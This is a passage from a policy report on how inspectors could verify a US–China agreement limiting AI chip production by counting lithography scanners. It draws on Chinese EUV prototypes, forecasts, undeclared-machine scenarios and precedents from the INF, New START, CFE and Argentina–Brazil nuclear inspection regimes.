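The light source is another problem. Asia Times describes two Chinese teams working on EUV light. One, led by a former ASML scientist, converts 3.42% of its laser energy into usable light, while commercial machines need about 5.5%. The other team's source reportedly produces around 100 watts, compared with almost 600 for ASML's. If a scanner's speed depended only on its light, a 100-watt machine would print about 38 wafers an hour, a sixth of the 230 that ASML's newest standard model can reach. It would be somewhat faster in practice, because loading and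 aligning wafers takes the same time at any power, but an immersion machine would probably still beat it, at about 69 wafers an hour with four exposures per layer.

The published accounts may describe one prototype or several. Chinese media reported in March 2025 that Huawei was testing an EUV machine in Dongguan, the city next to Shenzhen. Tom's Hardware mentions a separate account of a prototype built around a light source from Cymer, ASML's American subsidiary. The Chinese authorities did not answer Reuters' questions, and a commentary in the state-aligned Global Times criticised its report without denying that the laboratory exists.

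China's government wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. ASML had its first working prototype in 2001 and installed machines at research partners from 2006. Chipmakers began commercial production with EUV in 2018 and 2019.

China has broken no arms-control promise by keeping the project secret, because no agreement requires either country to declare its scanners, though some of the parts may have reached Shenzhen in breach of other countries' export rules. If a treaty required declarations, China would have to reveal the laboratory by the day the first ones were due or start out in violation. Negotiators could make disclosure easier by promising not to penalise a country for machines it had built or acquired before that date.

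### How soon could Chinese machines matter?

Forecasts of Chinese lithography differ by a decade or more, partly because the forecasters use different definitions of success.

| Forecast | Basis | Immersion machines | EUV machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | How long ASML took | Making 7-nm chips at commercial scale by 2032–2038 | Making 5-nm chips at commercial scale by 2037–2044 |
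| UBS, September 2026 | Chinese patents | High-volume production of machines by 2028–2031 | Unlikely before about 2036 |
| Dylan Patel, March 2026 | Analyst's judgement | Fully Chinese machines by 2030 | "Pre-commercial" machines by 2030 |
| People close to the Shenzhen project, December 2025 | Inside knowledge | None given | Working chips by 2030 |

The AI Futures Project starts with how long the same steps took elsewhere. It compares Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype to ASML's machines of about 2007. ASML shipped a model that could make 7-nanometre chips eight years later, and TSMC began selling such chips 11 years after the 2007 machines. Adding eight and 11 years to 2025 gives 2033 to 2036. A second method compares whole industries. TSMC's 7-nanometre production came 30 years after the first DUV research machine appeared in 1988. Adding 30 years to SMEE's founding in 2002 gives 2032. Counting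 instead from ASML's and SMEE's first 248-nanometre machines gives 2038.

For EUV, the forecasters compare the Shenzhen machine to demonstration models that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008, which gives an estimate of 2037 to 2039. Their industry-level method adds 23 years to the start of China's effort, the time between the founding of an American-led EUV consortium in 1997 and TSMC's 5-nanometre production in 2020. This gives 2038 if the effort began with an industrial plan in 2015, or 2044 if it began in earnest in 2021.

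This method is easy to check, but it rests on the history of one company. The AI Futures Project says China could be faster because it knows which of ASML's approaches failed, can recruit ASML's former staff, has far more state money and may be able to use AI for research. Other factors would slow China down. Its suppliers have less experience than Zeiss and other long-established firms, and its chipmakers have usually preferred ASML's machines to domestic ones that produce more faulty chips. The ranges are best read as a starting point, as the project intends.

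Analysts at UBS, a Swiss bank, used patents on light sources and lasers to judge how mature China's EUV technology is. TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade* reports that they put China where ASML was in 2004, about 15 years before ASML mass-produced EUV machines. If China also took 15 years, it would reach mass production in 2041, which is within the AI Futures Project's range. But patents are an incomplete guide because they cover separate inventions and do not show whether a whole machine works. A secret project might also not file any.

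The two forecasts cover different milestones for immersion machines, which may be why they seem to disagree more there. UBS expects China to make the machines in high volume within two to five years, while the AI Futures Project is forecasting when fabs will use Chinese machines to make 7-nanometre chips on a commercial scale. China could build dozens of scanners by 2030 that still lack the precision for 7-nanometre production.

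Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the earliest date for EUV, but the AI Futures Project points out that his term "pre-commercial" could describe ASML's machines at any time from 2006 to 2019. In The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026), Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist at Hanyang University in South Korea, says he thinks China could demonstrate a single EUV machine but is unlikely to have one fit for high-volume manufacturing within ten years.

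An agreement to limit AI chips would have to guard against undeclared production earlier than most of these dates, because a government that badly wanted undeclared chips could accept costs and failure rates that would ruin a company. Between about 2030 and the late 2030s, China might therefore have EUV machines that aren't commercially viable but could still make some advanced chips. These machines would probably be few and break down often.

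### American equipment that a treaty might miss

No American company sells complete scanners, but the United States is funding new lithography technology. In June 2026 the Commerce Department finalised a $150 million award to xLight, a Californian company (NIST, *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight*, 2026). The money will help build a prototype EUV light source at the Albany NanoTech Complex in New York. The source is a free-electron laser, which produces light from a beam of fast-moving electrons. xLight plans to build these lasers outside fabs, each supplying up to 16 scanners (xLight, 2026).

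A treaty that counted scanners would leave out light sources, because they do not print anything. The count would then be a poorer guide to production. If brighter sources increased the output of 16 scanners by a quarter, the fab would gain the equivalent of four more scanners without changing its declaration.

Substrate, a start-up in San Francisco, is developing a machine that prints chips using X-rays from a particle accelerator. Bits&Chips' *US startup Substrate raises $100M to take on ASML and TSMC* reports that the company says it has printed 12-nanometre features with a prototype. That is finer than the dense lines a standard EUV machine can print, although the two measurements are not directly comparable. Substrate employs about 50 specialists and has not disclosed the wavelength it uses or when it expects to start production, according to heise's *Chip lithography with X-rays aims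 to challenge ASML and TSMC*.

Substrate also plans to use its machines in its own fabs rather than sell them, as SemiAnalysis' *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool* explains, so an inspector would have no sale, export licence or customer's order to check. In a comparable Chinese project, Tsinghua University is working on an accelerator-based EUV light source and has reportedly received money for a test site in Xiongan, near Beijing.

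American negotiators might want to exempt research machines to protect company secrets, but the same exemption would cover the Shenzhen prototype. In the United States, it could cover Intel's high-NA machines in Oregon, which are at a development site, and the $10 billion high-NA EUV research centre that Albany NanoTech is setting up. *Schumer Celebrates Arrival of Cutting Edge Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, from Senator Schumer's office, describes the Albany centre as part of a shared facility for developing new chips.

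A treaty's wording would therefore decide much of what each side had to declare. The table compares two possible definitions. The first covers only immersion and EUV scanners that make chips for sale. The second covers any machine, including one used for research, that can print lines with a half-pitch below 50 nanometres. That threshold lies between the resolution limits of the best dry scanners and those of immersion scanners.

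| Equipment | Immersion or EUV scanner used to make chips for sale | Any machine that prints below 50 nm half-pitch |
|---|---|---|
| Aishengna's immersion scanners | Only after testing ends | Yes |
| Shenzhen EUV prototype | No | Only once it can print such lines |
| Intel's high-NA machines in Oregon | No, while used for development | Yes |
| Substrate's X-ray machine | No | Probably, from what the company says |
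| Canon's stamping tool in Austin | No | Yes |
| xLight's light source | No | No |

The second definition is much better, but it would let a country keep a prototype secret until it worked. A treaty could close that gap by also requiring countries to declare machines under construction and light sources above a certain power. Each added requirement would expose more research and give both sides more reason to object.

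The American projects are more open than the Chinese one. The government has announced xLight's funding and location, and Substrate has given interviews and published images of its wafers. But xLight and Substrate publicised their work by choice or to obtain funding, and they could keep later machines secret. A classified American scanner would be as hard for the public to discover as the one in Shenzhen was for most of 2025.

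### Three ways to keep a scanner off the list

A country could fail to declare a diverted import, a domestically made machine in a declared fab, or an entire hidden fab. These would look quite different to an inspector.

| | Diverted import | Domestic machine in a declared fab | Hidden fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a foreign maker have a record of the machine? | Yes | No, though it may have sold some parts | Only if the scanners are imported |
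| Could a routine inspection reveal it? | Yes, if it is missing from a declared site | Yes, if inspectors see the whole production area | No |
| Does it need a new building? | Possibly | No | Yes, or the conversion of an old one |
| How much else must the country buy? | Parts and servicing | Parts, and more materials for the fab | A full set of chipmaking equipment and materials |

A diverted import is a foreign machine that has left its recorded location or reached a buyer unknown to the seller. American suspicions in 2026 that an ASML EUV machine had reached China were about this kind of diversion. A diverted machine has a serial number and a history, so inspectors know what to look for. But a missing machine may have been scrapped or dismantled rather than hidden. Chinese auctions were still selling older ASML equipment in October 2025, and the Shenzhen team took such machines apart. An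 agreement would need records of scrapped and dismantled scanners, including their main parts, or inspectors could spend months looking for a machine that no longer exists.

In China, the most immediate risk is an undeclared domestic machine in a declared fab, because Aishengna's first customers are well-known chipmakers. No foreign company could say how many of these machines there should be, but inspectors would already have the right to visit the fabs and would only need to walk through the scanner rooms. A fab might ask them to stay out of some areas to protect its secrets, and an undeclared machine could be in one of those areas. An agreement could reduce this risk by also making Aishengna and SMEE declare their assembly plants, so that inspectors could count new machines as they left, which would be little work at about 20 machines a year.

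Only a challenge inspection could reveal a hidden fab. But a hidden fab is a much larger undertaking than a hidden scanner, because it also needs machines for coating, etching, cleaning and measuring wafers, as well as very pure water, a reliable power supply and hundreds of trained staff.

### What an undeclared machine would leave behind

Purchases are the earliest sign of an undeclared scanner. A scanner works alongside a coater track, a machine that spreads the light-sensitive film, or photoresist, on the wafer and develops the pattern after exposure. Fabs usually buy the two together, and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron had 89% of the track market in 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. If a fab bought 11 tracks for immersion work but declared ten immersion scanners, an inspector would have good reason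 to ask about the extra track, though it might be a replacement for a broken one.

Photoresist deliveries could also point to a hidden scanner. Four Japanese companies sell 72.5% of the resist for 193-nanometre scanners, and Chinese suppliers make less than 1% of the kind used in immersion machines. Resist goes bad, often within a year, so a hidden scanner would need regular deliveries. But one additional scanner in a fleet of 300 would raise China's consumption by only about 0.3%, less than the normal monthly change.

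Purchases are most useful as evidence when the buyer has no declared use for the goods. China has no declared EUV machines, so a large order for EUV photoresist would be suspicious, although the Shenzhen laboratory would need some for testing. In the United States, where fabs run about 40 EUV machines, the same order would attract no attention.

This evidence will weaken as China buys less from abroad. Domestic companies supplied 35% of the equipment that Chinese fabs bought in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier, and the government now requires at least half the equipment for new production capacity to come from them. Their share is lower in lithography, at 18%. Reports differ on how much Aishengna depends on imports. One Tom's Hardware article says that many critical parts come from Japan and that late deliveries have limited production to five machines in 2026, while another says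 it isn't known whether the machines contain any Japanese equipment. If the first is right, Japanese suppliers may know roughly how many scanners Aishengna can build.

The people working on a lithography project are harder to hide than the parts, but tracking them reveals less about the machines. Such a project needs specialists in optics, lasers and precision mechanics, who are scarce. The institute that helped with the Shenzhen prototype's optics advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers on its website, and a team at another institute filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Job advertisements and patents can show that a country is working on EUV, and sometimes roughly where, but not whether it has finished a machine. Although thousands of engineers were involved in the Shenzhen project, Reuters didn't report the prototype until nearly a year after it was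 completed, and needed sources with direct knowledge of the project.

Satellites can see buildings under construction, along with their cooling equipment, gas tanks and power lines. A large advanced fab can use 100 megawatts or more, which is difficult to hide from someone with access to electricity data. These signs help to find a hidden fab but do not show what kind of chips it makes, because a factory for simple power chips can look much the same from above as one for AI processors. A single scanner is harder to spot than a fab. Even an EUV machine uses only about a megawatt, less than many ordinary factories, and adding one inside a declared fab would change nothing visible from outside. Light sources driven by accelerators are easier to see than those driven by lasers. Tsinghua's accelerator design would need a ring 100 to 150 metres in circumference, although it could look like an ordinary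 research facility.

Within a declared fab, inspectors could compare the number of wafers with the number of scanners. Suppose a fab declares ten immersion scanners, and its records show that they run 80% of the time. Eleven scanners running 73% of the time would produce the same number of exposures. A fab could explain a difference that small as maintenance or slow orders, so this comparison would expose a large group of undeclared scanners more reliably than a single one. Inspectors would also need access to production records.

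Finished chips are good evidence of how a fab made them, because laboratories can cut them open and measure their structures under electron microscopes. TechInsights, a Canadian analysis company, found SMIC's newest process, N+3, in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor and concluded that SMIC had used DUV (*Can China even build data center AI chips?*, 2026). Ahmad and Wagner measured the same process and found that the closest metal lines repeat every 32.5 nanometres, a half-pitch of about 16 nanometres (*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, 2026). Even two immersion exposures can only reach a half-pitch of about 19 nanometres, so SMIC must have used a more demanding form of multi-patterning.

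If a later Chinese chip had features that could not be made with a reasonable number of immersion exposures, that would be strong evidence of an undeclared EUV machine, but it would not show where the machine was or whether there were others. An ordinary 7-nanometre chip would reveal even less, because an undeclared immersion scanner prints the same patterns as a declared one. Laboratories can also examine only the chips they obtain. Phone processors are on sale in shops, but an AI chip could go straight from a hidden fab to a secret data centre.

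## How did earlier agreements treat parties with unequal holdings?

Inspectors would need the right to follow up evidence of an undeclared scanner, and the United States and China would have to agree how many visits each could make. Earlier negotiators faced the same question over missiles, tanks and uranium. In each of the five cases in the table, the parties differed in what they owned or in what they had to hide.

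| Agreement | How the parties differed | Inspection rule | Nearest standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Soviet Union had more than twice as many missiles | Same yearly quota, one factory watched on each side | Equal rights |
| New START, 2010 | United States had more launchers, Russia more sites | 18 visits a year for each side | Equal rights |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, 1990 | Warsaw Pact had far more tanks | Visits in proportion to declared units | Equal assurance |
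| Argentina and Brazil, 1991 | Different enrichment plants, and only Brazil was building a nuclear submarine | Equal seats, one formula for both countries | Equal rights, with some equal assurance |
| Euratom and the "voluntary offers" | Some states had nuclear weapons | Full inspection for some, selected civilian plants for others | Equal burden, in part |

### Equal quotas for unequal arsenals

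The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846, according to International Information Programs, a US State Department office. The gap was wider in warheads, at almost four to one, because each of the 654 Soviet SS-20s could carry three. The treaty listed about 130 Soviet sites and about 30 American ones.

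Both sides nevertheless received the same quota of short-notice visits. It began at 20 a year, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and later fell to 15 and then 10. At the initial rate, if each side had spread its visits evenly across the other's sites, an American site would have had one about every 18 months and a Soviet site one every six and a half years. That ratio is close to the one in the first section's invented case, where equal quotas made one country four times as likely to be caught.

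Other parts of the treaty made up much of the difference. In the summer of 1988 each side could visit every site on the other's list to check the initial count, without using up its quota. Inspectors could also watch the missiles being destroyed and confirm that each base had closed. The Soviet Union had more missiles and bases, so it received more of these visits. The total ban also helped, because even one complete missile found after the deadline would have been a violation.

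Each side could also keep up to 30 inspectors at the gates of one factory. The Americans went to Votkinsk in Russia, which had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty permitted. The two missiles had similar first stages, so a banned missile might have left the plant disguised as a permitted one. The inspectors measured the containers leaving the plant and X-rayed some of them. The Soviet inspectors went to Magna, Utah, where Hercules had made stages for the American Pershing II. The United States had no working plant that posed the same problem, and in that case the treaty allowed inspection of a former factory instead. Both sides had equal rights, but the Americans learned far more at Votkinsk than the Soviets did at Magna.

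Neither side could demand to inspect a site that had never been on the list. The United States had proposed such a right early in 1987 but dropped the proposal when the Soviet Union began to show interest, because Soviet inspectors could have used the right to enter American military and intelligence sites. A US government message, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message*, presents the final rules as a way to check on the Soviet Union while protecting those sites. To check that the list was complete, both sides had to rely mainly on satellites and other intelligence.

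Many of the American missiles were in Europe, so the United States could not grant access to them on its own. Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany signed a separate agreement to admit Soviet inspectors, and East Germany and Czechoslovakia did the same for American inspectors. To protect the hosts, the treaty barred each side from using more than half of its yearly inspection quota in any one of these countries. The Netherlands accepted inspections even though no missiles had yet arrived at its base in Woensdrecht. West Germany also owned 72 older Pershing missiles, which the treaty did not cover. The two powers could conclude the treaty only after Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised to scrap them.

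The inspections ended in 2001, as planned, after 13 years. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile and withdrew, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). The equal quotas worked well while both countries were destroying their missiles, but they had expired before the most serious alleged violation.

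New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited long-range nuclear weapons and allowed each side to make 18 inspections a year. Ten were for bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers, and eight were for other sites, such as storage depots. When the treaty took effect in February 2011, the United States had 882 deployed missiles and bombers and Russia had 521. But Russia had about 35 sites open to inspection, roughly twice as many as the United States. On average, an American site could be inspected about once a year and a Russian site about once every two years. Each country had more of something the other wanted to check, which may have made equal quotas easier to accept.

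Under New START, inspectors could also count objects without learning how they worked. Every missile and bomber had a unique number, which inspectors could check against a shared database. At a missile base, the hosts first declared how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked one missile, and the hosts opened its nose to show the warheads under individual covers, so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

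The two countries carried out 328 inspections, nearly as many as the quotas allowed, before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020. The inspections never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

### Quotas that grow with the number of units

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) dealt with a greater imbalance. In 1988 NATO estimated that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had about 51,500 tanks in Europe and that its own members had 16,400. The Warsaw Pact's figures, published two months later, were 59,500 for itself and 30,700 for NATO. The two alliances had used different counting rules, so they first had to agree on what to count.

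The treaty set equal ceilings for the two groups of states. Each could keep 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 36,000 armoured combat vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Fact Sheet* (2022). The Warsaw Pact had broken up by the time the treaty took effect, and its former members divided the eastern allowance among themselves.

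The inspection rules, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Inspection*, instead made each state accept visits to a set percentage of its declared units, such as regiments, air wings and storage sites. The percentage changed over time. The table applies it to two invented states with no foreign troops on their soil.

| Period | Share of units open to a visit | State with 200 units | State with 40 units |
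|---|---|---|---|
| First 120 days | 20% | 40 visits | 8 visits |
| Each of the next three years, while states cut their forces | 10% | 20 visits | 4 visits |
| Following 120 days | 20% | 40 visits | 8 visits |
| Each later year | 15% | 30 visits | 6 visits |

The larger state accepts five times as many visits, but a unit in either state has the same chance of being visited. Under the assumptions of the hypothetical case in the first section, a state cheating at one declared unit would have a 15% chance of being caught in a normal year, whatever its size. No other rule among the five cases comes closer to equal assurance. The rule also has a simple justification, since a state with more units has more places to cheat.

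The quota is weak because it depends on the state's declaration. If the larger state left 20 of its 200 units off the list, it would have to accept 27 visits a year instead of 30, and inspectors would make no routine visits to the missing units. A state could also reduce its visits by merging small units into larger ones. Merging units would hide less than omitting them, because inspectors could see everything that belonged to a unit, but they could stay at a site for no more than 48 hours.

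Challenge inspections were meant to cover what the declarations left out. An inspecting state could choose any area of up to 65 square kilometres, no more than 16 kilometres across. Each challenge inspection replaced a routine visit, and in later years they could account for up to 23% of the total, or six or seven of the larger state's 30. A state could not refuse a visit to a declared site, but it could refuse a challenge inspection if it offered other assurances.

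The protocol also spread the burden of inspections. No state had to accept more than half of its yearly visits from any one country. Visits to forces stationed abroad counted towards the quota of the country they belonged to, so a visit to an American unit in Germany did not use up a German visit. Officers from both countries normally escorted the inspectors. The question of whose quota a visit counts towards would also arise for TSMC's and Samsung's fabs in the United States.

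Inspectors could see only as much as they needed to count the equipment and identify its type. The hosts could cover sensitive items with shrouds, but had to say whether a tank or other weapon subject to limits was underneath and, if so, satisfy the inspectors about how many there were. They could also keep inspectors out of rooms, including offices and laboratories, if the only doors were no more than two metres wide, because a tank would not fit through.

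Before the treaty was signed, the Soviet Union avoided some of the limits by moving tens of thousands of weapons east of the Ural Mountains, outside the area that the treaty covered. It then assigned three army divisions to its navy and argued that the limits did not apply to them. Other members objected, and in 1991 the Soviet Union agreed to count the divisions' equipment. The weapons beyond the Urals remained outside the inspection system. An agreement that counted only scanners on US and Chinese territory would similarly miss those in Taiwan and South Korea.

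The CFE treaty nevertheless produced thousands of inspections and led to the destruction of more than 50,000 weapons. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023.

### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil were rivals with secret nuclear programmes in the 1970s and 1980s. Argentina built a plant at Pilcaniyeu that enriched uranium by pushing uranium gas through membranes, and Brazil's navy developed centrifuges, which spin the gas at high speed. Both processes can make fuel for power stations or, with further enrichment, material for bombs. In 1991 the two countries created a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Later that year they signed the Quadripartite Agreement with ABACC and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate. The agreement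 provides for safeguards, the accounting and inspections that check whether nuclear material remains in peaceful use.

Argentina and Brazil each name two of the four members of ABACC's governing commission and six of the 12 members of its secretariat. The top two officials, one from each country, exchange posts every year. Inspectors from each country visit the other's plants. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) shows that the amount of inspection is very unequal.

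| ABACC in 2024 | Argentina | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities | 50 | 25 |
| Enrichment plants | 2 | 3 |
| Power reactors, including one under construction in each country | 5 | 3 |
| Inspections and checks of plant design | 91 | 82 |
| Unannounced inspections | 2 | 15 |
| Inspector-days | 156 | 387 |

Brazil received about 15 inspector-days per facility, compared with three for Argentina. Part of the difference came from an unusual operation at Brazil's Angra 2 power station, where inspectors had to be present almost continuously from April to September while the station moved used fuel into dry storage. The annual report gives the resulting rise in total inspection effort as nearly 40% in one place and 60% in another. If the whole increase came from Angra 2, Brazil would still have had between about 180 and 230 inspector-days without it, more than Argentina had at twice as many facilities.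 Inspection effort therefore seems to depend on the type of plant and material, even though the two countries have equal control of the agency.

The Quadripartite Agreement, published in the Centre for International Law's *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991), uses the same approach for the IAEA's own visits. It sets maximum levels of routine inspection for each type of facility. In the table, an inspector-year is 300 days, and E is the amount of nuclear material, in "effective kilograms", that a plant holds or processes in a year, whichever is greater.

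| Facility | Most routine inspection in a year |
|---|---|
| Any site with up to 5 effective kilograms | One visit |
| Larger reactor or sealed store | 50 inspector-days |
| Larger plant with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% | 30 × √E inspector-days, or 450 if that is more |
| Other larger plants | 100 + 0.4 × E inspector-days |

Effective kilograms put different materials on one scale. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one. For most enriched uranium, effective kilograms equal the weight in kilograms times the square of the enrichment, so a kilogram enriched to 4% counts as 0.0016 and a kilogram enriched to 90% counts as 0.81. A plant with ten tonnes of 4% uranium would have 16 effective kilograms and a limit of about 106 inspector-days. With the same weight of 20% uranium, it would have 400 effective kilograms and a limit of 600 days. The same formula applies to Argentina and Brazil,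 and it allows more inspection where a diversion would be more dangerous. Finding a similar scale for scanners would be harder because, as the second section showed, the number of immersion machines that equal one EUV machine depends on what the fab is making.

The agreement also lets either state remove nuclear material from normal safeguards to power a submarine, though only Brazil is preparing to do so. The state must tell the IAEA the amount and type of material, and the normal rules apply again once the material leaves that use. The IAEA has no right to approve the project or learn its military secrets. Brazil told the agency in December 2021 that it wanted to begin talks on these procedures (IAEA, 2024). In a 2026 statement, Brazil said that it had consulted regularly with both agencies since 2022 and that the submarine would run on low-enriched uranium. The submarine is now due in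 2038, 13 years late (Petrov, 2026, *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short*). Identical wording for both countries has therefore given Brazil an option that is worth little to Argentina. Nobody yet knows whether the IAEA can keep track of the fuel.

ABACC has outlasted the inspections under the INF, New START and CFE treaties. It reports that it carried out 119 inspections at 75 facilities in 2025, drawing on 98 inspectors. But its political task was easier, because by 1991 Argentina and Brazil had both returned to civilian rule and neither still wanted a bomb.

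### The hidden centrifuges at Resende

The most serious test of the arrangement was a dispute over what inspectors could see inside a plant. Brazil was preparing to open a commercial enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, with centrifuges designed by its navy. IAEA inspectors who visited in April 2004 could not see many of the centrifuge parts. Brazil argued that competitors might learn its technology if inspectors saw more. The IAEA wanted a better view to be sure nobody was diverting uranium.

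Brazil wanted to keep inspectors from seeing the magnetic bearings in its centrifuges. Squassoni and Fite explain in *Brazil as Litmus Test* that the centrifuges used two of these bearings instead of one, which Brazil considered a commercial advantage. The proposed rules would reportedly have given plant staff two hours to cover the bearings before inspectors entered, and Brazil said that was too little. Critics suspected another motive, and there were persistent rumours that Brazil had copied a foreign design and was hiding where it came from.

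In October 2004 Brazil let IAEA inspectors see pipes and valves but kept other components behind panels, the Arms Control Association reported. Brazil and the IAEA reached an agreement in principle the next month. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said the agreement would allow credible inspections while protecting Brazil's commercial secrets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005). Squassoni and Fite report that Brazil could apparently keep the bearings covered in the first part of the plant but had to redesign the casings in later parts. The IAEA would add seals, cameras or similar measures where uranium gas entered and left the machines.

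The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* gives the critics' case against hiding centrifuges from inspectors. Inspectors who can't see the centrifuges must compare the uranium that goes in with the uranium that comes out, and some always remains in the pipes or is lost in measurement errors. This method may work for a small plant but not for a large one, because the uncertainty grows with the amount of uranium handled. If measurements are accurate to 0.2%, the uncertainty is two kilograms a year at a pilot plant that handles one tonne, and 200 kilograms at a plant that handles 100 tonnes.

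Counting scanners would be easier in one respect than inspecting the centrifuges at Resende, because inspectors might only need to confirm that each scanner was there and which model it was, without knowing what was happening inside it. If an agreement also limited what the scanners could print, the same dispute over access would arise, because a fab's masks and production records are at least as sensitive as Brazil's centrifuge bearings.

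### Different duties for nuclear-armed states

The other agreements tried to treat the parties as equals, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 did not. It requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. The five states it recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) have no such duty.

West Germany and Japan were among the countries that objected during the negotiations. They feared that inspectors would disrupt their civilian nuclear industries and perhaps leak their secrets, while American and British competitors would face neither risk. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American nuclear sites to the IAEA as well, except those with direct importance for national security. Britain made a similar offer. France, the Soviet Union and China later made offers too,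 and by 1989 all five countries had signed "voluntary offer" agreements.

Under these agreements, each nuclear power decides which of its civilian plants are eligible, and the IAEA chooses which of those to inspect. The agency has limited money and little reason to spend much of it looking for diversion in a country that already has nuclear weapons. The American list has included more than 200 sites, but the IAEA has usually inspected only a few. The offers therefore did more to reduce complaints about unequal burdens than to make the burdens equal. They gave other states almost no assurance about the nuclear powers' weapons, and were not intended to.

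But some of the plants were sensitive. Squassoni and Fite list centrifuge plants in Britain and China among those where the IAEA had applied safeguards. China has therefore already admitted foreign inspectors to an advanced industrial plant without a general duty to do so, although it chose which plants to offer.

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, spread the burden of inspection more evenly. It began in 1958 with France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg as members. Its inspectors check civilian nuclear material, but not material for defence, in every member state, whether or not that state has nuclear weapons. A French factory that makes fuel for power stations therefore has the same Euratom obligations as a German one, although France's obligations to the IAEA are much lighter than Germany's. Britain was subject to the same system until it left Euratom.

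These unequal duties have survived more than half a century, but they have caused lasting resentment. Squassoni and Fite describe a long-standing Brazilian complaint that the rules protect the advantages of developed countries. That complaint resurfaced in 2004 in response to proposals to restrict enrichment to states that already had it. China might object in the same way to an agreement that exempted American research fabs while opening Chinese factories to inspection, even if the United States offered to admit inspectors to some ordinary plants.

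### How well do these cases fit lithography?

In most of these agreements, the parties or their allies built the equipment that inspectors counted. American and Soviet factories made the missiles, and the main armies in Europe got most of their tanks from within their own alliances. Inspecting states relied on visits, satellites and other intelligence to check declarations. Scanners differ because the Dutch and Japanese makers have sales records that neither party wrote, so a party making a false declaration would have to match those records or explain the difference.

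Brazil's nuclear programme is a partial exception. Brazil bought its first power reactor from the American company Westinghouse, and in 1975 it agreed to buy a complete set of nuclear technology from West Germany, which required safeguards on the technology at the urging of the United States. Suppliers can impose conditions before the parties agree on anything, and the Dutch and Japanese governments may have some of the same influence over lithography machines.

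That advantage will shrink on the Chinese side. If Aishengna meets its production targets, roughly 8% of China's immersion scanners will be domestic by the end of 2027. The United States has no equivalent programme. A rule that let each country watch the other's scanner factories would let American inspectors into Aishengna's plant but give Chinese inspectors almost nothing to inspect. The INF negotiators accepted a similar mismatch at Votkinsk and Magna, but under that treaty each country gave up a whole class of missiles in return for the other doing the same. China would want something in return for opening its most important new factory, and could ask for access to the start-ups Substrate and xLight, or to the Californian plants where ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes light sources.

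The INF Treaty left both sides with none of the missiles it covered, and the CFE Treaty and New START gave them equal ceilings, but an agreement on scanners would probably leave the United States with EUV machines and China with many more immersion machines. Inspectors could not assume that a machine they found was a violation, as they could with an INF missile. They would have to check it against a list, so the opening count would matter more than it did in 1988. The CFE rule that no country could send more than half of the inspectors would not help in an agreement with only two parties.

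The military treaties are a poor guide to inspecting fabs because governments own their missiles and tanks and can order soldiers to admit inspectors, while many scanners belong to private companies with competitors in the other country. The nuclear cases are closer, since they involve civilian plants and commercial secrets. But ABACC's inspectors work in the nuclear industries of Brazil and Argentina, which helps them understand what they see. Intel and SMIC would hardly accept each other's engineers as inspectors, and most of the other people who know these machines well work for the companies that built them.

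## What do the makers know about the machines they have sold?

ASML, Nikon and Canon know more about where their scanners are than anyone except the fabs that own them. They know who first bought each machine, and their engineers visit many of the machines for years afterwards. An inspectorate could check a country's declaration against the makers' records of these sales and visits. But in 2026 ASML used its records to argue that none of its EUV scanners was in China, and senior American officials still had doubts two months later.

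### How ASML follows an EUV machine

ASML's record of an EUV machine starts at its headquarters in Veldhoven, the Netherlands, where staff assemble the machine and give it a serial number. Some of the most important parts come from two German companies. Zeiss makes the mirrors, and Trumpf makes the laser that turns tin droplets into plasma. Both know how many sets they have delivered, which gives a partial check on ASML's figures.

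ASML needs a licence to export the machine outside the European Union, so the Dutch government has its own record of the buyer and destination. According to Shah, Dey and Peverieri in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*, the Dutch foreign ministry says the rules also cover listed components and technology.

ASML takes the machine apart to ship it. The machine weighs about 180 tonnes and travels in large cargo planes, as Liu explains in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (2026). ASML's engineers then reassemble it at the fab and spend months adjusting it. By the time the machine can print chips, ASML has its delivery address and employees who have worked in the room where it stands.

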